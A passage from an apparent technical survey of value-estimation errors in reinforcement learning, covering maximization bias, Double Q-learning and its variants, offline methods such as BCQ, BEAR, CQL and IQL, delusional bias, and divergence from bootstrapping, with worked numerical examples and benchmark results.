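Bootstrapping adds this excess again at every step. Suppose a state has two actions, both of which lead back to the same state with no reward, so every true value is 0. The estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and in each round the network misses its targets by fresh standard normal noise. After the first round the higher estimate averages 0.56, so the next targets average $0.99 \times 0.56$, also about 0.56. The targets after that average 1.11. If $m$ is the expected maximum of the noise, the average excess in the targets approaches

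$$\frac{\gamma m}{1-\gamma}$$

which is about 56 for two actions and 180 for eighteen. With a single action there would be nothing to choose between, and the same noise would leave errors that average zero and have a typical size of about 7.

The noise in this example never shrinks. In a table with suitably decreasing learning rates, such noise averages out and the bias disappears in the limit, by Watkins and Dayan's theorem, but a network's fitting errors may persist.

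Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse the problem. They assumed that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. On average, $n$ random points cut this interval into $n+1$ equal pieces, so the highest point lies one piece, or $2\varepsilon/(n+1)$, below the top. If all $n$ actions are equally good, the expected maximum is therefore too high by

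$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

and the target by $\gamma c$. If one action is so much better than the rest that the error ranges do not overlap, the excess is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation tasks to be near the bad extreme, because many movements lead to almost equally good places, and board games to be nearer the good one.

They then considered a task where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Along the best path, the estimated values should rise towards the goal. The last action before the goal has the value 1, and the expected estimate for each earlier action is

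$$q_i = \gamma\,(q_{i+1} + c)$$

if the full excess occurs at every step. The action just before the last one then gets $\gamma(1+c)$, which is more than 1 if

$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

Under this condition, the estimates rise with distance from the goal, so moving away from it looks better than moving closer, and Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, $c$ is 0.067 and the limit on $\gamma$ is 0.9375. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimates would be 1 for the last action before the goal, 1.06 one step further back, then 1.11 and so on, towards 6.6. The excess grows with distance because the episode ends at the goal, so no bootstrapping inflates the last action's value.

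Lowering the discount factor does not always help, because it also shrinks the true differences between neighbouring values far from the goal. A variant of the argument assumes that all the values along the path are correct except the one being updated. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, no discount factor works unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0094.

These conditions concern average errors and do not prove that any particular training run will fail. Thrun and Schwartz also tested the idea on a simulated robot that could take five actions and had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the best of their six function approximators, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the weaker approximators often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

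Their assumption of independent errors is doubtful for a network, as they acknowledged, because one set of weights produces all the estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) drops this assumption. Suppose that $m$ actions have the same true value, that the errors in their estimates sum to zero, and that the average squared error is $C$. Then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

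The same researchers showed that the bias can occur without randomness. They fitted polynomials to the exact values of ten equally good actions, leaving out different states for each action. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. More flexible polynomials matched every sampled value but were less accurate between samples, which increased the overestimation. A larger network may therefore fit its data better but overestimate more where data are sparse.

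### Separating selection from evaluation

Q-learning uses the same estimates to select the next action and to evaluate it, so a lucky error that gets an action selected also raises its value in the target. In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Each experience updates only one of them, chosen at random. When it is the turn of $Q_1$, the target is

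$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

where "arg max" means the action with the highest estimate. $Q_1$ selects the action and $Q_2$ supplies its value. For an update to $Q_2$ they swap roles.

If the errors in $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are independent and average zero, the value from $Q_2$ is correct on average for whichever action $Q_1$ selects. But $Q_1$ sometimes selects an inferior action, so the target is on average at or below the best action's value. The table gives the target's expected error relative to that value for two actions with independent standard normal noise. The action gap is the difference between their true values.

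| Action gap | Select and evaluate with one set | Select with one set, evaluate with the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.24 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

Double Q-learning thus replaces an upward bias with a downward one, which may be larger. Waltz and Okhrin (2022) note in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* that for various distributions, no unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists.

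Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced, applies the idea without training another network. In an ordinary DQN, the target network both selects and evaluates the next action. In Double DQN the current network selects and the target network evaluates:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^{-}\big)$$

The separation is only partial, because right after the program copies the weights, the two networks are identical and the target is the ordinary Q-learning target again.

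Clipped double Q-learning is common in actor-critic methods, where a separate policy network (the actor) chooses the actions. The actor proposes one next action, two critics evaluate it, and the lower value goes into the target. Despite its name, the method differs a good deal from Double Q-learning, because both critics train on the same data towards the same target. It also lowers the estimate even when there is no overestimation to correct. When the choice of action doesn't depend on the critics' errors, the lower of two independent standard normal errors averages −0.56. When the action is the one that one of the critics rates higher out of two equally good actions, the average is −0.28.

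Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, returned to the original Double Q-learning scheme and trained two action-value functions on separately drawn batches, each using the other's evaluation. Each function has its own target copy, and the bootstrapped targets use only these copies.

| Method | Selects the next action | Evaluates it |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Target network | Target network |
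| Double DQN | Current network | Target network |
| Deep Double Q-learning, updating $Q_1$ | Target copy of $Q_1$ | Target copy of $Q_2$ |
| Minimum of two critics | Policy network | Lower of two critics |

### A shared error at the junction

None of these methods helps at the junction if both networks have the same error. Suppose both estimate the value of the untried swerve in state B at +12. Selecting the action with one network and evaluating it with the other again gives a target of 10.8 for the shortcut, and so does using the lower of the two estimates. The vehicle therefore takes the shortcut and swerves.

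A small disagreement between the networks is also not enough to change the vehicle's choice. If $Q_2$ rates swerving at +9, the target for $Q_1$ is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, which is still higher than the 7.2 for the long way. Taking the minimum of the two ratings also gives 8.1. With either method, the vehicle would prefer the long way only if one network rated swerving below 8. If the vehicle reached B anyway and followed the lower rating, it would brake only if that rating was below 5, the value of braking.

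Two networks are quite likely to share such an error. In Double DQN, one network is an old copy of the other. Critics trained on the same records have the same gaps in their data. Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately start their two functions from identical weights because this can make training more stable, so an untried action begins with the same value in both. Selecting an action with one network and evaluating it with the other removes the bias that comes from picking the highest of several estimates with independent errors, but it cannot reveal an error that both networks share.

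### Measurements on Atari games

In 2015, Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN with the same network and settings, changing only the target. They compared the average estimated value during training with the discounted return that the best learned policy actually obtained. DQN overestimated the return in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates grew enormously, and its scores dropped when the growth began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns and its training was more stable, which suggests that overestimation caused at least part of DQN's instability and lower scores in those games.

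On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. When games began from positions taken from an expert's play, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. The effect varied by game, with Road Runner rising from 233% to 617% and Centipede falling from 63% to 21%.

Newer measurements show that Double DQN reduced the bias but did not remove it. Nagarajan and colleagues trained their agents on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. To make the games less predictable, the simulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one. During regular test phases, the researchers averaged the network's predicted values for the actions taken and subtracted the average discounted return that followed.

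By this measure, Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents found no rewards. The main version of Deep Double Q-learning, whose two functions share all layers but the last, reduced the overestimation in 42 games. It learned better than Double DQN in 47 games, and its aggregate score, an average over the middle half of all runs, was 31% higher.

Two separate networks lowered the estimates further, often below the true values. They still scored 23% above Double DQN in aggregate, though below the version with shared layers. On 11 of the games, the team then gave each function its own replay memory. This lowered the estimates again, but it greatly reduced the scores of the separate networks. Reducing overestimation therefore did not always improve play. Because the architecture and the data also changed, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the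 bias.

The measure can also miss errors that matter for safety. It averages over the states the agent visited and the actions it took there, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, and it excludes even serious errors on actions the agent never took.

### When overestimation does harm

If every estimate is too high by the same amount, such as 50, the ranking of the actions and the greedy policy stay the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN learned to play Pong optimally although it slightly overestimated its returns.

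Overestimation can reverse a choice when it is larger for some options than for others. Suppose an agent first goes left or right and then picks one of several actions with random rewards. On the left there are 2 actions, each worth 0.1 on average, and on the right there are 18, each worth −0.1. All rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so after 25 tries of each action, the average rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest average on the left is then expected to be $0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.56 = 0.21$, and on the right $-0.1 + 0.2 \times 1.82 = 0.26$. The right side is worse but looks better because, with more actions, at least one average is more likely to be far too high. The left side looks better only after about 40 tries of each action, because halving the bias takes four times as much data.

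In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) analysed this kind of problem and found that Q-learning and Double Q-learning can both fail in it with the same settings, each on a different side. They propose estimating how much each action's returns vary and giving more weight to the Double Q-learning target where they vary most. In a similar test in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020), Q-learning often made the wrong first move in early episodes and Double Q-learning did not.

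Overestimation can be useful while an agent explores, since it may lead the agent to try an action and learn from the result. But maximization bias does not specifically favor the actions most worth trying, and an agent that learns only from old records cannot try any actions.

Underestimation is also dangerous. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the starting state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for a reward of 1. Leaving takes it to a state where every action earns 1 forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. The network's estimates differ from their targets by random noise of up to 1 in either direction.

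Suppose the current estimate for the starting state is 100. The target for staying is $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100.1$, and the target for leaving is 100. These targets differ by only 0.1, far less than the noise, although the true gap is 10. The agent therefore often chooses to leave, which keeps the estimate for the starting state low, and the low estimate keeps the gap small. Ren and colleagues found a stationary point of Double Q-learning where the starting state has a value of 100.16 and the agent stays only 62% of the time. The correct solution, at 110, is also stationary, so what the agent learns can depend on its initial estimates.

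In a simulation with 1,000 runs, nearly a third had not found the correct solution after 200,000 updates. The others escaped the wrong solution through favorable streaks of noise. Clipped double Q-learning has the same problem in a slightly altered example.

Ren and colleagues prove that each stationary point in their model equals the true value of the policy that the noise produces, so the value of 100.16 is accurate for the agent's actual behaviour. A comparison of predicted and achieved returns would find no bias, even though the policy earns almost 10 less than it could.

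Plain Q-learning does no better here. In the state where all actions are equal, the noise adds an average of 1/3 to the maximum in every round. This inflates that state's value from 100 to about 133, above the true value of always staying, which is 110. The estimates settle with both states near 133, and the agent stays only about 60% of the time. The correct solution is no longer stationary, because overestimating the value of leaving would move the agent away from it.

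Several methods therefore try to adjust the bias rather than always reduce it. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum over a chosen number of estimates, and raising that number moves the bias from positive to negative. Waltz and Okhrin average the estimates that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the highest one, and the strictness of the test controls the bias. Ren and colleagues build a coarse table from the agent's recorded experience, calculate cautious values from it and use them as a lower bound on the bootstrapped target. In their two-state example, a lower bound of 100.5 was enough for the agent to escape the bad solution, although a bound set too high would cause overestimation again.

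## Target policies that the data or the network cannot support

Maximization bias arises even when the records contain every action many times. The error can be much larger when the maximum in the target picks an action that the records do not contain. This happened at the junction, where no evidence supported the estimate of +12 for swerving. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. A target can also be wrong when the records contain every action, because it may combine choices that no single setting of the network's weights could produce. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier called this *delusional bias* in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

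### Actions missing from the records

Extrapolation error arises when the recorded states and actions differ from those the current policy would reach. The data may contain no records of an action, as with the swerve, or too few to show how often each outcome follows it. Even with enough records, the loss gives most weight to what the behaviour policy did most often, so the network may estimate values poorly for the states and actions the current policy would reach.

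Fujimoto and colleagues show that tabular Q-learning on fixed records converges to the optimal values of a different decision process, whose transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies. In that process, any unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to the action's initial estimate. In the junction example, Q-learning therefore learns the correct values for a process in which swerving earns a reward of 12.

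More gradient steps do not remove the error, because no term in the loss compares the estimate for swerving with an outcome. Updates for other actions may shift that estimate through shared weights, but not reliably towards the true value. Further training also brings the estimate for the shortcut closer to its wrong target of 10.8.

Extra training steps can also make the error grow. In the earlier example of a state whose two actions lead back to it without reward, suppose the records lack one action and the network's value for it is always 2 higher than for the other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the recorded action starts at 1.98 and rises towards 198.

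More records of the same kind do not help either. A million drivers who all brake at B provide no information about swerving.

### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an actor-critic method called DDPG. They trained agents that never acted themselves on three sets of data:

- **Final buffer:** all the transitions from another DDPG agent's million training steps, with heavy noise added to its actions for variety.
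- **Concurrent:** the transitions that another agent was collecting, with both agents training on the same data at the same time.
- **Imitation:** a million transitions from a fully trained expert.

In all three tests, the learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. The acting agent tried the actions it overrated and trained on the results, whereas the learner could not test its own errors. In the imitation test, the learner soon preferred actions that the expert did not take.

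Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, tested whether more data would help. They trained an actor-critic method on expert records of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative while the estimated values were large and positive, and adding records did not close the gap. Ordinary actor-critic learning often did well on records from a random policy, even though the behaviour in them was much worse. A random policy tries all actions, so this result supports the explanation that the value errors came from actions missing from the expert records.

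The problem also occurs with deep Q-networks. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) collected 10 million transitions in each of nine Atari games from a partly trained DQN, which acted randomly a fifth of the time in most episodes and almost never in the rest. A new DQN trained only on these transitions did poorly. The best of the three standard methods they tried, which learns a distribution of returns instead of an average, usually did worse than the noisy DQN that had collected the data.

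Agarwal and colleagues had reported better results that year. They trained standard methods on 50 million transitions from an agent's entire training history, and these methods performed about as well as an agent that could act in its environment. The transitions came from many successive policies and probably covered far more of the actions that a new policy might choose.

### Limiting the target to recorded actions

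The most direct remedy is to leave unrecorded actions out of the maximum. In a table, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) uses the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of records. At the junction, this excludes swerving, so the shortcut gets a target of 4.5 and the vehicle takes the long way. In the variant where braking earns 10 and half the drivers stalled, the maximum is taken over braking and stalling. The shortcut gets 9, and the vehicle improves on the average driver.

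Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy that stays within the records, and that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and records that continue from every next state until the episode ends. Determinism matters because a single transition then shows exactly what an action does in that state. If swerving instead earned 20 one time in ten and caused a crash otherwise, and the only recorded swerve was a lucky one, the method would value swerving at 20.

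With a neural network, exact membership in the records is too strict a test, because most states occur only once. The version for DQNs therefore trains a second network $G(a|s)$ to predict the recorded action, and allows an action in the target only if

$$\frac{G(a'|s')}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a|s')} > c$$

With $c = 0$ this is Q-learning, and as $c$ approaches 1 it becomes imitation of the most common action. The Atari tests used $c = 0.3$. At that setting, if a fifth of drivers took one action and the other four-fifths all took another, the less common action is excluded because the ratio of their shares, 0.25, is below 0.3.

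This version of BCQ beat every other method tested in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the data-collecting agent with its random moves removed. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that when the data contain little exploration, the result is closer to robust imitation than to real improvement.

For continuous actions such as motor forces, BCQ samples likely actions from a model of the records, adjusts each slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In the 2018 tests it matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. One dataset came from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this expert, but plain imitation did not.

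Kumar and colleagues argue that this kind of constraint is too tight when the data come from a nearly random policy, because resembling that policy means acting almost at random. Their method, BEAR, aims to allow any action that the behaviour policy took with at least some small probability, regardless of how often. To analyse the choice, they consider the set $\Pi$ of policies allowed in the target. Apart from a constant factor on the first term, their limit on the final value error is

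$$\frac{C(\Pi)\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{L(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average error in fitting the targets, for the allowed policy that makes it largest. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the recorded states, and $L(\Pi)$ is the most that a single update can lose because the best actions are not allowed. Allowing more policies raises $C$ and lowers $L$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multipliers are 10,000 and 100, so the bound is useful for showing the trade-off but not for predicting a policy's performance.

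In practice, BEAR measures the statistical distance between a few of the policy's actions and a few from a model of the records. With only four or five samples, the distance gives little information about how common each action is, so it mainly penalises actions outside the recorded range. Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on a million transitions each from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies, with five training runs. BCQ did poorly on random data and ordinary actor-critic learning failed on near-optimal data, but BEAR learned from both. BEAR also beat both methods on data from the partly trained policies, although its performance sometimes declined in long runs.

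### Learning without querying unrecorded actions

BCQ and BEAR still need a model of which actions are in the records, and that model can be wrong. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never evaluates an unrecorded action during value learning. As Cho, Choi and Hong (2026), in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it trains a separate state value $V(s)$ on recorded actions with the loss

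$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, actions valued above $V(s)$ get nine times the weight of those valued below it, which moves $V(s)$ towards the value of the best recorded action. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is then $r + \gamma V(s')$, with no maximum over actions.

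In the junction variant where half the drivers braked and received 10 and half stalled and received 0, this gives B the value $10\tau$. The target for the shortcut is then $9\tau$, which exceeds the 7.2 for the long way if $\tau$ is above 0.8. The network's estimate for swerving has no effect.

IQL trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, braking gets about 22,000 times the weight of stalling. The policy network may still give some probability to an unrecorded action, but not because of an inflated value estimate.

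The method can undervalue good actions that are rare. If only one driver in ten had braked, $\tau = 0.9$ would give B a value of 5, and the vehicle would take the long way, which earns 7.2, instead of the shortcut, which earns 9. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 would give B a value of about 9.2, and the vehicle would take the shortcut. But a high $\tau$ also gives more weight to actions whose estimates are too high by chance.

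### Penalising unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 method from a group that included some of BEAR's designers, keeps all actions available but lowers the estimates for those outside the data. One common version adds the following penalty to half the average squared TD error:

$$\omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

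Both averages are over the records, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest estimate in each state, so training lowers high estimates. The second term raises the estimates for recorded actions.

In a table, setting the derivative to zero shows where the estimates settle. Let $\pi_b(a|s)$ be the share of records in state $s$ with action $a$, let $T(s,a)$ be the average target, and let $p(a|s)$ be proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Then for recorded actions

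$$Q(s,a) = T(s,a) - \omega\left(\frac{p(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

An estimate ends up below its target if the policy $p$ favours the action more than the records do, and above it if $p$ favours the action less. Averaged over the actions of $p$, the reduction is

$$\omega\left(\sum_a \frac{p(a|s)^2}{\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

which is never negative.

This average is a lower bound on the value of $p$ only under several conditions. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh the errors that limited records cause in the targets. If $p$ matches the recorded behaviour exactly, the reduction is zero, so no $\omega$ is large enough. The targets must average over $p$, because the maximum in a Q-learning target can still select an estimate that is too high. The derivation also assumes that the estimates are stored in a table, and it applies only to recorded states. A network may fit the targets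 imperfectly, and lowering one estimate may shift others.

Suppose that in one state, a common action accounts for 90% of the records and is worth 9, while a rare action accounts for 10% and is worth 10. The targets are exact and $\omega = 1$. The estimates settle at about 9.20 for the common action and 8.23 for the rare one, and $p$ takes the rare action 28% of the time. The average estimate under $p$ is 8.93, below its true value of 9.28, so the lower bound holds for $p$. It fails for the greedy policy, which takes the common action even though that action is worse, because the estimate of 9.20 for that action exceeds its true value of 9.

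At the original junction, the penalty keeps lowering the estimate for swerving because the records contain no swerves to counteract it. The estimate for braking settles near 5, so the shortcut gets a target of about 4.5 and the vehicle takes the long way. The penalty applies whether or not the missing action is dangerous, so it would also lower the estimate for an unrecorded emergency manoeuvre worth +20.

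### What pessimism costs

Pessimism means deliberately lowering value estimates where data are thin. It protects against untested high estimates, but it also discards correct guesses about untried actions along with wrong ones, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If every recorded driver had stalled at B, a strict version of any of these methods would choose stalling, although braking earns 10. Ordinary Q-learning might do better if the network had seen drivers brake at similar junctions and generalised correctly.

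Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that a policy can stay close to the data and still be unsafe. Offline methods do not usually assume that the records exclude unsafe states. Suppose the records cover 200 drivers who overtook on a blind bend, each with a one in 200 chance of a collision. There is a 37% chance that the records contain no collision, and every method described here would then treat overtaking there as well supported and harmless. Lim and colleagues therefore start from a behaviour policy that they assume stays within a safe set of states, and penalise the learned policy for departing from it. The protection depends on that assumption, and they acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe records may still leave the safe set.

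### How newer methods compare

Cho and colleagues compared IQL with TD3+BC, a simple actor-critic method, and with several newer methods. TD3+BC trains its policy to choose actions with high estimates while staying close to the recorded ones, by minimising

$$-\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{S} + \frac{\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2}{\kappa d}$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, $S$ is the typical size of the estimates and $d$ is the number of action dimensions. A larger $\kappa$ gives the policy more freedom to depart from the records.

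In TD3+BC, the same policy selects the agent's actions and supplies the next actions in the targets. Cho and colleagues' method, RAPO, trains a separate policy for each purpose and adjusts each policy's $\kappa$ during training. It judges the policy for acting by estimated improvement, and the policy for targets by how little its updates change the targets. IQL's targets do not depend on its policy, so RAPO adjusts only $\beta$ when applied to IQL.

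The tests covered 15 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot data. Each score averages four training runs, with 50 test episodes per run. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Method | Nine locomotion tasks | Six maze tasks | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 80.8 | 31.7 | 61.2 |
| IQL | 78.6 | 55.4 | 69.3 |
| IQL with RAPO | 81.2 | 62.1 | 73.5 |
| TD3+BC with RAPO | 91.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

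The best of the other recent methods averaged 77.6. BCQ, BEAR and CQL were not included. IQL and TD3+BC scored about the same on locomotion, but in the two largest mazes TD3+BC scored 0 and IQL scored about 35.

Cho and colleagues plot the learned settings of the TD3 version for four datasets, and on three of them the acting policy ended up with more freedom than the target policy. This is partly by design, since RAPO penalises changes in the targets. It also fits the way errors spread, because an overrated action at test time affects only the behaviour and doesn't feed into earlier estimates as it would in a target.

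Keeping actions close to those in the records does not solve every problem with bootstrapping. The one-step method that did poorly on Park and colleagues' button puzzles also kept its actions close to the recorded ones.

### Choices that no single policy can make

The maximum in a Q-learning target picks the best action separately for each next state. A table can represent every combination of these choices, but a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent them all. A target may therefore depend on a sequence of actions that no greedy policy of that network could produce.

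Lu and colleagues show this with four states, $s_1$ to $s_4$, and no discounting. In every state the agent can "go" or "stop". Going leads to the next state, and going from $s_4$ ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in $s_1$, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to $s_4$. The best plan is to go every time, for a return of 2.

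The estimates depend on only two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

| State | Estimate for going | Estimate for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
| $s_2$ | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | 0 |
| $s_3$ | $-\theta_1$ | 0 |
| $s_4$ | $-\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |

A greedy policy goes in $s_2$ only if $\theta_1$ is positive, and in $s_3$ only if $\theta_1$ is negative. No greedy policy can do both, so none can achieve a return of 2. The best available policy stops in $s_1$ and goes in $s_4$, for an expected return of $0.3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. The weights $\theta_1 = -2$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$ produce this policy.

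Q-learning does not settle at those weights. They give an estimate of 2 for going in $s_3$, so the target for going in $s_2$ is also 2. The estimate for going in $s_2$ is −1.6, so the update raises $\theta_1$ to close the gap. But a higher $\theta_1$ lowers the estimate in $s_3$ that produced the target. When the agent explores with random moves half the time, the weights settle at about −0.235 and 0.279. The estimates in $s_4$ are then 0.279 for stopping and 0.235 for going, so the agent stops in both $s_1$ and $s_4$ and earns 0.3.

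More data would not help, and neither would limiting the maximum to recorded actions, since the agent tries every action. A larger network could represent the best plan in this example, but no network of fixed size can represent every combination of choices. This limit does harm if good policies need the combinations that the network cannot represent.

### Policy-consistent backups

To remove the bias, Lu and colleagues replace the single number in each target with a list of possible values. Each value is paired with an information set, which is the set of weights for which the later actions it assumes are greedy. When the algorithm combines values from different states, it keeps only combinations that some setting of the weights can satisfy.

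In the example, the algorithm works backwards from $s_4$, where going is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0. It keeps both values and their conditions:

| Choice | Condition on later choices | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Go in $s_3$ | Go in $s_4$ | 2 |
| Go in $s_3$ | Stop in $s_4$ | 0 |
| Go in $s_2$ | Stop in $s_3$, the only compatible choice | 0 |
| Stop in $s_1$ | Go in $s_4$ | 0.5 |
| Stop in $s_1$ | Stop in $s_4$ | 0.3 |

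The algorithm never credits a policy that goes in $s_2$ with the value of 2 for going in $s_3$, because the two choices require opposite signs of $\theta_1$. At the start, going is worth 0 and the best consistent value is 0.5, so the algorithm finds the best policy the weights can represent. Lu and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the values are stored in a table and the network only restricts the policy.

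In tests with random features, standard methods produced policies with zero value in 9 of 10 trials on a 4-by-4 grid and in all 10 on a 5-by-5 grid. The policy-consistent methods came close to the best possible return.

This approach may have to track a very large number of information sets. For two actions, $n$ states and a linear function of $d$ features, the upper bound on that number grows roughly as $n^d$. With 1,000 states and 10 features, this is about $10^{30}$, although the actual number may be far smaller. The algorithm must also check each combination for consistency. For linear functions this means solving a system of inequalities, but for deep networks the check is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

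### Delusional bias in deep networks

Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, replaced the exact check with a penalty. Let $\sigma(s')$ be the action that a target assumed in state $s'$. The penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{s'}\sum_{a'} \max\big(0,\; Q(s',a') - Q(s',\sigma(s'))\big)$$

It is zero if the updated network still ranks all the assumed actions first. Otherwise, it grows with the amount by which the values of other actions exceed theirs.

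Adding this penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ improved DQN in only 11 of 19 Atari games, and Double DQN in the same number. When the researchers chose the best $\lambda$ for each game, the penalty helped in all but three games for DQN and all but two for Double DQN. That comparison is biased towards the penalty, because it had five chances to beat each baseline.

The full method also tracks several networks that make different assumptions about future actions. The team started from DQNs trained on 200 million frames and retrained only the last layer on 4 million more. The average score across 59 games rose by 189%, but a few games had very large gains, including a 35-fold increase in Venture.

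A fairer baseline also trained 16 versions of the last layer, but without the penalty. The full method was at least 10% better than this baseline in 16 games, 1 to 10% better in 19, about the same in 16, and more than 1% worse in 8.

Su and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that trained DQNs suffer from delusional bias. The penalty could also help by preventing sudden changes in the greedy policy, whether or not that policy's choices were consistent. Retraining only the last layer restricts the available policies more than training the whole network would. The results suggest a modest effect in most games but do not measure the bias directly.

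### Errors without bootstrapping

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) describes inconsistent targets as one result of a wider problem. A network may fit the states its policy visits and still give arbitrary values to states the policy avoids, and the next greedy choice depends on the values of both kinds of state.

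In one of their examples, an agent starts by going left or right. Each path then passes through two states before the episode ends. The approximator has to give the first state on each path the same value as the second state on the other.

| Path | True value of first state | True value of second state |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −1 |
| Right | 2 | 3 |

The first move earns nothing, so going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 2. If the agent goes left and the approximator fits the returns exactly, the first state on the right gets a value of −1, so left looks better. If the agent goes right instead, the first state on the left gets a value of 3, compared with 2 on the right, so left still looks better. The agent therefore always ends up going left, the worse option, even though its value estimates are correct for every state it visits.

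This algorithm knows the rewards and transitions and fits true returns, so neither bootstrapping nor missing data causes the error. Young and Sutton suggest that training on a fixed mix of states might help, but that depends on the mix. Equal weights on all four states would give the first state on the left a value of 1.5 and the first on the right 0.5, so the agent would still go left. It would go right only if the first state on each path had more than twice the weight of the state that shares its value.

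## Feedback loops, instability and divergence

The wrong estimate for swerving at the junction stayed at +12, but training can also make an error grow. An update moves a prediction towards its target, and because the same weights produce both, the target may move too. If the target moves further than the prediction, the gap between them widens and the estimates can grow without limit.

### Two states and one weight

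*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with the simplest example, which goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A process moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The function approximator has a single weight $w$ and gives state 1 the value $w$ and state 2 the value $2w$, so it is exactly right when $w = 0$.

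Suppose training updates only state 1. The prediction is $w$ and the target is $2\gamma w$, so the TD error is $(2\gamma - 1)w$. With learning rate $\alpha$ the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)w = \big(1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big)\,w$$

The multiplier exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 1.098, so a weight of 1 grows to about 107 after 50 updates and 11,500 after 100. The weight keeps growing because each update raises the target almost twice as much as the prediction.

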